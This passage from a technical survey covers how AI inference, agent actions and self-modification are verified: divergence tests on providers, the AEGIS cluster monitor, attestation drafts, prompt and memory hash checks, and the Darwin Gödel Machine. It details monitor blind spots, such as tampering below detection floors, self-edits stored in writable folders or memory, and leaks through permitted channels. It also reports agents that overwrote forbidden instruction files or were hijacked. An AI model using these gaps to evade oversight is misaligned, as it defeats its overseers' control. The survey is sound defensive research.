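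The table below reports accuracy as AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen batch of tokens from a faulty set-up has a higher divergence score than a randomly chosen batch from an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The last column counts only thresholds that wrongly flag fewer than 1% of honest batches, a limit that matters to a verifier who runs thousands of checks. The figures are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check.

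| Fault | Method | Tokens | AUC | AUC with under 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | Token-DiFR | 300 | 0.9993 | 0.9768 |
| 4-bit weights | Activation-DiFR | 2 | 0.9997 | 0.9854 |
| 8-bit cache | Token-DiFR | 300 | 0.9218 | 0.5866 |
| 8-bit cache | Token-DiFR | 3,000 | 0.9976 | 0.9302 |
| 8-bit cache | Activation-DiFR | 16 | 1.0000 | 0.9984 |
| Temperature 1.1 | Token-DiFR | 10,000 | 0.7688 | 0.4975 |

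Token-DiFR detects 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 output tokens, and Activation-DiFR does so within 2. Token-DiFR needs more tokens because the difference it has to detect is small. The quantized models still chose the reference token at 92 or 93% of positions, compared with 95 to nearly 100% for honest set-ups.

Token-DiFR missed the small change in temperature because the threshold had to allow for differences between several kinds of hardware that an honest provider might use. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the provider, it detected even this change within a few thousand tokens.

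In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues also checked five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. They set the temperature to zero, which removes the random choice and the need for a seed. Groq's answers were close to those of the full-precision model, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt template, which probably explains much of their divergence. A high divergence score is therefore evidence that a service departs from the verifier's specification, but its answers may not be worse.

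### What to log and what to hold

Token-DiFR requires the provider to keep the prompt, output tokens, seed and sampling settings, and to disclose how its software turns the seed into random choices. Activation-DiFR also requires the provider to compute and store the fingerprints as it generates each answer. The verifier needs the approved weights, a trusted program to run them and a set of honest answers for setting the threshold. A verifier who checks only at temperature zero doesn't need the seed, but learns little about ordinary requests, which a dishonest provider could handle differently.

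With better logs, the verifier may not need a threshold at all. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran many models repeatedly under fixed conditions and got results that matched to the last bit. The exceptions were some quantized models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. For other models on NVIDIA chips, a provider would have to log five things:

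- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the precision it used
- how it divided the model among chips
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at every step

Any mismatch would then count as a failure. The verifier would not need the same chips as the provider, because Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and reproduced, bit for bit, what four types of NVIDIA chip calculated for one block of a small model. The program does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include most of the leading models. Providers can also remove the dependence on batch size, and *LLM-42* (2026) reports that the widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang have adopted a way to do this. Karvonen and colleagues still expect services that mix chips and software to need statistical checks.

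Customers of a closed model cannot use these methods because they cannot obtain the weights. One option is to recompute the output inside a trusted execution environment, which lets the customer check the result without seeing the model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes such a system, which covers fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) as well as answers. Another option is a cryptographic proof that the provider computed the answer correctly. In a test reported in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the verifier did not need the weights and took only 46 seconds, but the whole process took about 13.9 hours for one inference, and the proof covered a sample of 5 of the calculation's 163 chunks.

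### Rebuilding a quantized model file

The methods so far require the verifier to know exactly which weights are approved, which is often not the case for quantized models. A developer typically signs the full-precision weights, and somebody else converts them into the smaller file that people download. The converter can sign that file too, but the signature only shows who made it. To check that the file was converted faithfully from the original weights, a verifier has to repeat the conversion and compare hashes.

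Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined how often this is possible for the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files, a common format for running models on personal computers. Two contained no model file, and none of the other 198 recorded the conversion environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings. For up to 148 of them, a verifier could obtain the original weights and any calibration data, so the missing record was the only obstacle.

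They then tried to rebuild eight files from four well-documented repositories. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the files in a popular 4-bit format. After they supplied one compiler setting and the precision used for each part of the model, seven of the eight files matched exactly on one type of processor and five on another.

The cause is again rounding. The conversion program divides the weights into small blocks and searches for the best scale for each. Some processors round once when they multiply and add, and others round twice. When two scales are almost equally good, that difference can change which one the program chooses, and therefore the stored weights. Liu and Tsai converted the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on an Apple computer and a Linux computer, and the results differed in three of four formats. Changing a compiler setting made the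 two computers' results match in all four, with no measurable loss of quality.

Tampering is harder to recognise when honest files differ from one another. In the 4-bit format, the change of environment altered 0.22% of the weights, most of them very slightly. To measure how much tampering these differences could hide, Liu and Tsai altered randomly chosen weights in honest files by one quantization step each, the smallest change the format allows. They then found the smallest share of altered weights that a statistical test could reliably distinguish from an honest rebuild. This detection floor was 0.02% of the weights when the verifier knew which two environments to compare, and about 0.2%, or about two million weights in the model they tested, when the verifier had to allow for five pairs of environments.

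The floor applies only to random changes in one family of models. The statistical test did not detect a deliberately targeted change, so Liu and Tsai base their proposed protocol on exact rebuilding. The floor results from current practice, and fairly simple engineering can remove it. If converters adopt the compiler setting and record the rest of the environment, altering even a single weight changes the hash, at least on the platforms tested.

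### Checking a system that changes its own weights

Recomputation can keep pace with changing weights if somebody issues a reference value for every version. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, did this while training a 32-billion-parameter model. Outside contributors' computers generated practice answers, and trusted central servers used them to update the weights. The servers published a hash with each new version so that contributors could confirm they had downloaded the right one. Validators then recomputed activations, using the method from *TOPLOC*, to check that the contributors had used the correct weights. Producing the evidence slowed the contributors' machines by only about 1%. The arrangement relied on the central servers to determine what each new version should be, which an update gate would have to do for a self-modifying system.

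Small changes are hard to detect when the reference is inexact. Suppose a gate approves a system's full-precision weights, but the system runs on a quantized copy made in an unrecorded environment. If the system then alters 100,000 randomly placed weights by one step each in a model the size of Liu and Tsai's, the change affects about 0.01% of the weights, which is below even the lower floor. A verifier with the exact hash of the approved copy would detect the change at once, but without that hash it cannot reliably tell the modified system from an unmodified rebuild.

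The smallest change detectable in a service's answers may differ from the smallest detectable in a model's files. Fine-tuning resembles self-modification more closely than quantization does, but Karvonen and colleagues did not test fine-tuned weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of such weights, using a method that needs no copy of the model. The method repeatedly sends a service the single letter "x" and compares the probabilities the service reports for the next token with those from an earlier date. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but every method tested had difficulty with LoRA, a popular kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The method also works only where a service reports probabilities, and it cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware.

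A verifier that rechecks only some answers may miss a change that affects few of them. If a share *p* of answers is wrong and the verifier checks *n* of them at random with an exact test, the chance of finding at least one wrong answer is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By Cankaya's calculation, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of catching a fault that affects one answer in a thousand. The same number of checks gives about a 0.3% chance of catching a fault that affects one in a million.

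The verifier reruns the model on the prompt in the log, so it may not detect changes to the harness. If an agent has rewritten its own standing instructions and logs them truthfully, the approved model will reproduce the agent's answers, and the check will pass unless the verifier also compares the instructions with an approved version.

Even an exact match shows only that the approved model produced the answer, not that the answer was safe. For example, rerunning the approved invoice program from the earlier example would produce a match because the program would pay the stranger again every time.

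## Checking an agent's actions on a computing cluster

Rerunning a model can confirm which program chose an action, but not whether anyone had permitted it. AEGIS, a system that Li and colleagues at Texas Tech University and NVIDIA built for scientific computing clusters, checks the actions themselves. Many research groups share such a cluster's machines and storage. An agent usually inherits all of its user's access, so if the user belongs to three projects, an agent started for one can read the data of all three.

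AEGIS mainly targets hijacked agents like the one described earlier. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone can block every hidden instruction, so AEGIS looks for actions the agent's task does not require.

### One job from profile to response

Suppose a biologist asks an agent to compare genome samples from one project. The job needs a profile, which declares what the agent may do. A profile has five parts, shown here with invented entries.

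| Part | Entry for this job |
|---|---|
| Files | Read the project's samples, up to 200 GB, and write only to its results folder |
| Network | Connect only to the model provider, and send at most 10 MB |
| Tools | Run Python and two named genomics programs |
| Execution | Run for at most four hours on one named machine |
| Data flow | Share nothing with other projects or agents |

The job then goes through five steps.

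1. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number in Slurm, the program that schedules work on the cluster. An attacker therefore cannot substitute a more permissive profile.
2. A monitor on each machine records six kinds of system call, the requests that a program makes to the operating system's kernel. These calls open a file, read data, write data, connect to an address, send data and start a program.
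3. Once a second, the monitor signs a bundle of evidence and sends it to a central verifier. The bundle lists the files the agent accessed, the amount of data it moved and a hash of its process's state. The verifier also issues random challenges, which prevent the monitor from delaying its reports.
4. The verifier compares the bundle with the profile, reaches a verdict and records it in a log that reveals later tampering.
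5. Another component carries out the response through Slurm.

| Verdict | Response |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None |
| Minor violation | Limit the job's processor time and memory |
| Moderate violation | Remove its access to shared storage |
| Severe violation | Suspend the job |
| Critical violation | End the job and revoke its credentials |

Like the runtime layer of the MITRE draft, the monitor places small programs inside the kernel. It uses a Linux feature called eBPF. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the kernel first analyses each program and rejects it unless it can establish, for example, that the program accesses memory safely. A monitor in the kernel also detects what a script does after the agent starts it, which the agent's own log may omit.

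AEGIS uses a central verifier because some attacks can be detected only by looking at the actions of several agents together. If one agent writes to a file and another reads it within a set time, AEGIS reports a possible covert channel.

### Test results

Li and colleagues tested the working system on one machine with 256 processor cores and 1,536 GB of memory. They used four classes of attack: hidden instructions in shared files, hidden instructions in temporary storage on a shared machine, a compromised tool, and several hijacked agents working together. AEGIS detected every class in all three trials. For larger studies, they replayed fixed sequences of actions in a simulation.

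| Measure | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to detection | Real machine, one-second interval | About 500 ms |
| Verifier's processor overhead | Real machine, one-second interval | About 0.04% |
| Slowdown of a single system call under constant use | Real machine | 4% to connect, 24% to open a file, 28% to read |
| Total overhead | Simulation | 1.1% with 10 agents, 4.0% with 500 |
| False alarms | Simulation, six harmless workflows with 42 actions | None |

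The detection time mostly reflects when the researchers started each attack, because a violation is detected only at the next report, as in the MITRE draft. Each attack began halfway through a one-second interval, which accounts for 500 milliseconds. Processing added less than a third of a millisecond. An attack that began just after a report would go undetected for almost a full second. The figures don't include the time Slurm needs to stop the job.

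This delay matters for small secrets, since many cryptographic keys take up only 32 bytes. On the real machine, the attacks sent between 50 and 519 bytes before AEGIS detected them. In three of the four attack classes, this was as much as the attack sent in the entire simulated run, so all the data had probably left before detection. AEGIS can cut short a large leak, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prevent the first violation. For the most sensitive resources, they suggest shorter intervals or blocking actions before they happen.

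In the simulation, AEGIS detected all four attacks. A filter for data leaks, an audit of file access and a strict sandbox each detected two, and software that analysed each agent separately detected none. Li and colleagues built their own versions of these four alternatives for the test, so the comparison is weak evidence about mature products.

They also switched off parts of AEGIS to see what each contributed. The declared constraints and related checks detected 75% of the attacks. Adding signatures, which are patterns found in known hidden instructions, raised this to 100%, but signatures are off by default.

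A list of permitted files detected nothing when used alone. Reaching 75% also required limits on data volume, a check for sensitive files and the comparison across agents. Removing any one of these from the full system also reduced detection to 75%, because the test had four attacks and each removal let through the one that the missing mechanism would have caught. The result shows that each mechanism can be necessary, but does not estimate the share of real attacks that AEGIS would catch.

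The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence. Even if the six workflows were a random sample of real work, no false alarms would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true false-alarm rate as high as 39% of workflows, since (1 − 0.39)⁶ is about 0.05. In a larger test, reported in *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a different monitor checked real agents' tool calls against written rules and wrongly flagged 8 of 80 harmless runs. Progent, an earlier system that permits only listed tool calls, wrongly flagged 47 of the same 80.

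### The difficulty of writing a correct profile

Li and colleagues argue that constraints make violations unambiguous. A classifier estimates whether an action looks suspicious, whereas a profile either permits the action or doesn't, and an attacker can't change that by rewording the hidden instructions. Most of the comparisons AEGIS makes are this clear, since a file is either on the list or not. The covert-channel rule is less clear because it depends on an adjustable time window, and two agents may use the same file by coincidence.

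However, even an unambiguous violation may be harmless if the profile is bad, and such a profile may also allow harmful actions. Li and colleagues concede that the guarantee is only as strong as the profile. In AEGIS, a person can write the profile, choose a template or have a language model infer it from the task description. Li and colleagues recommend human review wherever the stakes are high.

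Language models can grant an agent too much access or too little. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* asked models to write file permissions for 120 computer tasks. Leading models often left out access that the task required while granting access to sensitive files it did not need. More reasoning made each model more consistent in its own kind of error. In a test on 100 office tasks, Noyan (2026) found in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, granted too much on 42% of tasks and too little on 11%. A much smaller model trained for this task granted too much on 23% and too little on 21%. Noyan also warns that an attacker who can alter the task description can obtain extra permissions.

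People may not do much better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent that sometimes exceeded its instructions. The share of excessive actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower among those who wrote standing rules than among those who reviewed each action separately. The rule writers set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved most of the excessive actions when asked. Cluster users have more technical knowledge, but they may be just as reluctant to decide in advance.

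A narrow profile also has drawbacks. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks with and without strict limits on network access, file access and privileges. The limits reduced success rates by 7 to 18 percentage points and raised the average cost per task by 16 to 167%. They made seven tasks impossible, which can explain at most 8 points of the loss. In many other cases, the agent did not reach a solution that the limits permitted.

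The right profile can also change while an agent works. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) give the example of a coding agent that only needs to read one project to summarise its open issues, but must write code when the user then asks it to fix a fault. They propose, but have not yet tested, giving agents a small set of permissions and letting them request temporary additions within limits the owner sets. A verifier would then need to know which permissions were in force at each moment, because an action forbidden at 10:00 could be permitted at 10:05.

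### Harm inside the profile

A profile can omit a limit that nobody thought of. Li, Chen and colleagues found that a set of NVIDIA's agent instructions placed no limit on retries, and an agent kept submitting jobs for graphics chips after each one failed. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem. If an AEGIS profile listed the submission command as a permitted tool, each attempt would comply with that rule. Such behaviour may be hard to distinguish from normal work, since *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) found that coding agents on clusters cancel jobs at 4.4 times the human rate as they experiment.

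A hijacked agent could also leak some data through its connection to its model provider. The genome agent is allowed to send 10 MB, enough for several thousand pages of text, and AEGIS counts the bytes but doesn't inspect their content.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) notes that system calls alone can't distinguish an agent writing an analysis script from a hijacked agent writing a malicious one. Its monitor therefore also reads the agent's messages to its model and uses a second language model to judge whether the actions fit the task. In one test, it detected that a hijacked agent was acting against its stated goal. This can catch harmful actions that a profile would permit, but the second model's judgement can be wrong.

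### Trust in the cluster's administrators

AEGIS assumes that the kernel, the monitors and the scheduler are trustworthy and that the verifier's keys remain secret. The cluster's administrators control all of these. The evidence AEGIS produces therefore helps administrators check an agent, but an outside data owner cannot use it to check the administrators independently.

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) criticises existing cluster safeguards because they stop monitoring a job once the scheduler accepts it and depend on the integrity of the machine they run on. AEGIS continues monitoring after the scheduler accepts a job, but it also depends on the machine's integrity. The paper proposes supervision rooted in hardware instead.

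### Which self-modifications AEGIS would notice

AEGIS detects a self-modification only if it leads to an action outside the profile.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent installs and starts a new program | Violation, unless the profile lists the program |
| The agent connects to a new service | Violation, unless the profile lists the address |
| The agent edits its own prompt or code in a protected folder | Violation |
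| The agent makes the same edit in a folder where it may write | Logged as permitted |
| The model provider changes the weights | Not visible |
| The agent reasons differently but takes only permitted actions | Not visible |

Operators can detect more changes to the harness by making its files read-only in the profile. In one of Li, Chen and colleagues' tests, an agent overwrote a file of standing instructions despite a rule against it. AEGIS would report such an edit if the profile protected the file.

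As in the MITRE draft, new Python code is harder to catch. If Python is a permitted tool, AEGIS limits which files and addresses a new script can reach but does not identify the script.

Each profile covers one job, but a self-modification can outlast the job. An agent might save new instructions in its results folder and load them in another job the next day, and both jobs would comply with their profiles. Cui and colleagues' monitor could at least help investigators trace the connection, because it marks every ordinary file that the agent's processes write and every process that later reads one. The monitor slowed their test workloads by 0.2 to 3.5%.

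AEGIS can fail to detect changed weights entirely, because the model often runs on a provider's computers, outside the cluster. The hash of the agent's process does not solve this, because a working process changes constantly and the profile contains no approved value to compare it with.

A profile enforced outside the agent does have one advantage over good behaviour learned in training, which is that it would still apply after a change to the model's weights. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model to avoid using unnecessary permissions, which raised its rate of safe success from 64% to 98%, but a later change to the weights could undo that training.

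However, the profile would not protect the quality of the agent's work. Suppose new weights make the genome agent discard samples that contradict the biologist's hypothesis. The agent would still open the same files, run the same programs and write a results table of about the same size, so the job would pass AEGIS's checks.

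## Proposed formats for attesting an AI agent

AEGIS reports to the administrators of the cluster where an agent works, but an agent may also ask another company's server for data or a payment. That server needs evidence in a format it can interpret without knowing the agent's operator. Two internet drafts from 2026 propose such formats, one to describe the agent and one to record its actions. Both are individual drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. No working group has adopted either, and neither is a standard.

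### A token that describes the agent

An Entity Attestation Token is a signed list of statements, called claims, about a device or program. The general format became RFC 9711 in April 2025, but it has no claims specific to AI models. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) proposes thirteen such claims.

| Subject | Claim | Content |
|---|---|---|
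| Model integrity | `ai-model-id` | A unique name for the model |
| | `ai-model-hash` | A hash of the file holding the weights and architecture |
| | `model-arch-digest` | A hash of the model's structure alone |
| Training provenance | `training-data-id` | A unique name for the training dataset |
| | `training-geo-region` | The countries the data came from |
| | `dp-epsilon` | A limit on how much one person's data could affect the model (lower is more private) |
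| Usage policy | `input-policy-digest` | A hash of the rules on which inputs the agent may process |
| | `data-retention-policy` | How long the agent keeps data, such as "none" or "24h" |
| | `capabilities` | The agent's general functions |
| | `allowed-apis` | The addresses the agent may call |
| | `allowed-slice-types` | The parts of a mobile network the agent may configure |
| Owner and software | `owner-id` | The person or organisation behind the agent |
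| | `ai-sbom-ref` | A reference to a list of the software the agent depends on |

A verifier can check some of these claims much better than others. Suppose the hospital from the earlier example requires an approved model hash and a retention policy of "none". In the proposed design, the hardware measures the trusted execution environment, which measures the model file and reports the hash, so the hospital doesn't have to rely on the agent's own statement of the hash. The retention policy is only a promise, and the signature identifies who made it.

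The training claims must also be taken on trust, because nothing on the running machine can measure where a dataset came from. Messous and colleagues recommend that verifiers compare claims with trusted registries, but verifiers must then trust whoever runs the registry. `allowed-apis` only states a limit, and enforcing it requires a monitor such as AEGIS.

An agent may use several models from different companies, so its token can contain other tokens, each signed by the owner of the component it describes. A lead verifier sends each part to a specialist verifier, and one failure normally makes the whole token fail. If the agent reaches a closed model through a cloud service, the agent's operator can't hash the weights, so the token gives the model's name and the verifier relies on the provider to vouch for the model.

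No claim covers the agent's prompt or memory. Messous and colleagues suggest that prompts and tools could be added later, but for now an agent that rewrote its own instructions could present the same claims as before. They also recommend hashing the model file instead of the weights in memory, so, as with the MITRE draft, the token would not show changes to the model while it runs.

Messous and colleagues report no implementation. The latest known version, 01, dates from February 23, 2026 and gave August 27 as its expiry date.

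### A signed record of each action

The other draft, *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026), covers past actions. In its example, a person authorises an agent to pay one supplier up to a fixed amount before a deadline. When the agent pays, its software signs a record with up to seven claims.

| Claim | Content for this payment |
|---|---|
| Action identifier | A unique label, which helps to detect duplicates |
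| Authority | A hash of the person's authorisation |
| Action | A hash of the payment instruction |
| Outcome | A hash of the payment service's result |
| Previous record (optional) | A hash of the record before this one |
| Platform evidence | A hash that links the record to a hardware report on the machine |
| Audit context (optional) | A label that helps an auditor find related records |

The recipient has to decide separately whether the machine was in an approved state and whether the authorisation covered this payment. If an approved machine submits the same payment twice, the hardware evidence is valid both times, but the recipient should refuse the duplicate.

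The record needs hardware evidence because the software that makes the payment also writes the record. An attacker who controlled that software could produce a false record with a valid signature. Hardware evidence can show that approved software was running, but it does not independently confirm the payment. Sokolov accordingly narrowed the draft's stated aim from providing evidence of what a system "did" in the July version to providing evidence of what it "reports it did" in the August version.

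The record must point to a hardware report, and the hardware must sign data that depends on the recorded outcome. Otherwise, an attacker with the recorder's key could attach a false outcome to the same valid report. One way to meet the second requirement is to extend a register in the Trusted Platform Module with the record's hash. Because the register changes with every record, the verifier can't check it against a single reference value. Instead, the verifier starts from the approved earlier value, repeats the extension and checks that the signed report is consistent with the result.

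Sokolov tested part of this with a simulated security chip and an open-source verifier called Veraison. The verifier accepted the expected outcome and rejected a different outcome and a report with one altered byte. The test did not implement the seven claims or check any authority to pay. It also showed that Veraison's sample code never checked the nonce against the expected value, so it could have accepted an old report.

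Linking each record to the one before it reveals changes in the middle of the sequence, but an operator could still delete the latest records or show different sequences to different people. Version 06 of the draft, dated August 31, 2026, was still the latest in late November and expires on March 4, 2027.

### Proof of Execution

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) proposes checking an entire run, because a single action can look acceptable even when the run as a whole is not. It represents the run as three objects, (*C*, *T*, *R*).

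- *C* is the contract. It states on whose behalf the agent acts, what it may do and for how long.
- *T* is the trace, a signed sequence of events that also shows which event led to which.
- *R* is the replay context. It holds what someone would need to reconstruct the run, including the versions of the agent and its policies, hashes of its model and memory, random seeds and saved responses from tools.

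The agent only proposes actions. A gateway allows or denies each one, an effector carries out the allowed ones, and a recorder signs the events. A validator then confirms that the three objects are well formed and makes five checks:

1. The gateway authorised the run under a contract that was current and not revoked.
2. The gateway approved every action that had an effect, and the action stayed within the approved scope.
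3. No lasting effect followed from a denied action.
4. The sequence of signed events is intact.
5. Each event matches the replay context.

For instance, an agent may have permission to look up share prices but not to trade. If it tries to place an order, the gateway denies the request and the recorder signs the denial. The third check fails if the record also contains a trade that follows from the denied request.

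Rhodes and Kang prove a bound on the chance that the validator accepts a run that broke one of the rules:

P(wrong acceptance) ≤ *δ* + *ε*₁ + *ε*₂ + *ε*₃.

Here *δ* is the negligible chance that an attacker breaks the signatures or hashes. The other terms are the chances that an effect is missing from the trace (*ε*₁), that the run depended on an undeclared input (*ε*₂), and that the recorder's clock fails (*ε*₃). The proof also assumes that nobody has compromised the gateway or the recorder.

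The bound identifies what an operator has to get right, but it doesn't show that the risk is small, because Rhodes and Kang do not estimate the three *ε* terms. The most important is probably *ε*₁. To keep it low, the operator should give only the effector the passwords and keys needed to make lasting changes, and the effector should wait for the recorder's confirmation before each one. An agent that obtained a leaked password could act without the effector, and the trace could still pass every check.

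Replay assumes that the same inputs always lead to the same next step. For a language model, this requires the same controlled conditions as bit-exact checking.

Rhodes and Kang built a prototype that runs on one machine. It added about 2.7 milliseconds to each test workload, an overhead of 66% for a very short task but 4.4% for a batch of fifty. It rejected every simulated attempt to bypass the gateway or alter the trace, in 10,000 trials of each kind. They note that these rejections follow from the design and confirm only that the mechanism works. As with an AEGIS profile, an agent can still pass every check while doing harm that its contract permits.

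### From checking to acting

Even a correct check can be out of date by the time the agent acts. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) makes a proposal that has this problem. It would control AI agents the way institutions control doctors and judges, by requiring independent evidence before a consequential act rather than monitoring the person's reasoning. To prescribe a controlled drug, an AI agent would go through four steps.

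1. The agent declares its intention to a central hub, which issues a random identifier for this request.
2. The agent collects signed statements from the patient records system, a drug-interaction service and the licence register. Each statement includes the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, then applies a fixed rule.
4. If the statements satisfy the rule, the hub carries out the action or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so.

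Suppose the licence register signs a statement at 12:00 that expires at 12:05. The regulator revokes the licence at 12:02, and the hub acts at 12:04. Every check passes, even though the licence is no longer valid. A shorter expiry time or a second check just before the action would reduce this risk, but Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that neither eliminates it.

The agent itself may also change between the check and the action. For this case, Mihalcea requires the agent to supply fresh evidence of its current capabilities, policy settings and permissions before a payment or another high-impact operation.

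When the fact being checked concerns a file, a hash can guarantee that the file used is the one that was checked. In Salfeld-Nebgen's other example, an agent requests the release of new software. The hub requires passing tests that cover at least 80% of the code, two approvals and no serious known vulnerabilities. If the testing service also signs a hash of the code it tested, and the hub releases only code with that hash, nobody can substitute different code after the tests. The paper's sample test statement contains no such hash, so an implementer would need to add one.

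Salfeld-Nebgen has published proof-of-concept code but no measurements. The proposal also does not stop an agent from reaching a harmful goal through a series of individually permitted actions.

### Comparing an agent with its registered version

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) uses a hash check to detect self-modification. A company registers each agent and stores a hash of its definition, which includes its prompt and tools. At the start of every task, a policy engine hashes the running definition and compares the result with the stored hash. The check scores 0 if the hashes match and 1 if they differ, where 1 means that a violation is certain.

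The engine combines this score with those of its other policies. If the scores are *p*₁, …, *pₙ*, the overall score is

*v* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*).

A single score of 1 makes *v* equal to 1, so an agent with an unregistered edit cannot start work. The operator may change the agent, but every change requires a new registration, which retires the old version. An edit made during a task goes undetected until the next task begins.

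The paper contains no experiments. It describes an engine that includes this check, which was still in development at Kyvvu, a company where Kaptein and Khan work.

Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested a similar check in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, but only in a simulation on one computer. In one attack, they added a harmful instruction to an agent's system prompt. Without the check, the attack failed in 27% of trials, because the model refused to follow the instruction, and with the check it failed in every trial. In another attack, they replaced the agent's model. This attack always succeeded without the check and never succeeded with it.

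These perfect results are unsurprising, because any edit to the prompt changes its hash. The simulation included ordinary tasks but no beneficial edits to the prompt, which the check would also have blocked. Nguyen and Husain have released a separate software package that lets one organisation check another's agent. The package relies on measurements from the agent's host computer, so a compromised host could send false measurements.

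### One rewritten line

Suppose a shop's customer service agent can edit its own prompt, and the shop compares the prompt's hash with an approved value. The table shows three possible edits to one line, with invented and shortened hashes.

| Version | Line in the prompt | Hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | Refund up to $100 if the customer asks. | 4c1e | Match |
| Safer | Refund up to $100 if the customer asks and the order exists. | 9b27 | Mismatch |
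| Equivalent | Refund up to $100 if a customer asks. | 71fa | Mismatch |
| Harmful | Refund up to $1,000 if the customer asks. | e05d | Mismatch |

The check gives the same result for all three edits. Comparing the hashes reveals nothing more about the edits, because a hash function produces unrelated values even for similar texts. Attestation can show that the prompt has changed, but not whether the change is good.

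The shop can forbid all edits, which keeps the approved value valid but rules out this kind of self-modification. Otherwise, it needs an update gate to check each edit before registering a new reference value. If it automatically registers whatever the agent writes, the harmful version will pass attestation too. Attestation can then stop the agent from bypassing the update gate, at least for the parts it measures.

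*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests tying an agent's credentials to its prompt, model, tools and memory, so that any change invalidates the credentials until someone reauthorises the agent. The paper notes that natural-language text would have to be hashed "meaningfully". An ordinary hash would force a new authorisation even for the equivalent edit in the table. A hash that stayed the same for that edit but changed for the harmful one would have to assess what the words mean, which is part of what the gate is for.

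### The same line in memory

The agent could also leave its prompt alone and save the harmful line in its memory, which it reads before every task. The prompt's hash would still be 4c1e. Nguyen and Husain's check covers only the model, tools and prompt, so it would pass even though the agent's behaviour had changed.

The shop could include the agent's memory in the hash, but then the agent would fail the check whenever it saved a customer's delivery preference. Someone would have to approve every new memory, or at least decide which kinds the agent may save without approval.

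*Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) proposes restricting who can update an agent's memory and linking the updates in a signed sequence. An intruder who inserted, changed or deleted an entry would break the sequence. However, if the agent has permission to write its own memories, a harmful entry it wrote would still be valid. An investigator could later establish when the agent wrote it, but only by reading the entry and recognising that it was harmful.

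A gate can test such entries before they take effect. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes one for agents that write their own rules. The gate replays up to five past sessions with the proposed rule and scores the agent's behaviour again. According to the paper, agents vary from run to run, so a small difference in score may be due to chance. The score also depends on which sessions the gate replays. If no customer in the replayed sessions asked for more than $100, the harmful refund rule could score as well as the approved one.

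## The Darwin Gödel Machine: self-editing judged by tests

Replaying a few old sessions is a small-scale gate that judges self-modifications by testing them. The clearest larger example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named it after the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that changes itself only when it can prove the change is beneficial. They consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes, so their system tests each change on coding tasks instead.

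### The loop

A run starts with one simple agent, built around a language model with two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other views or overwrites whole files. An archive holds this agent and its working descendants. Each round has four steps.

1. The system picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few working children.
2. Another language model reads the logs of the parent's attempts at coding tasks and proposes one general improvement. The parent writes that improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
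3. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and then 50 more if it passes this first stage. On one of the two benchmarks, the strongest agents attempt 200 in total.
4. The system adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise, the system discards it.

An agent that solves a share *α* of its tasks and has *n* working children gets the weight

*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*).

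An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. For example, an agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has nine working children has a weight of 0.050. An agent that solves 20% and has no children has a weight of 0.047, so the system is almost as likely to pick it.

The archive accepts agents that score worse than their parents, so its gate is unsound by Moser and colleagues' definition, which requires a sound gate to accept only improvements. Zhang and colleagues made the gate lenient on purpose, because a poor version can lead to a good one. Two ancestors of their best agent on one benchmark scored below their own parents, and a strict gate would have rejected both.

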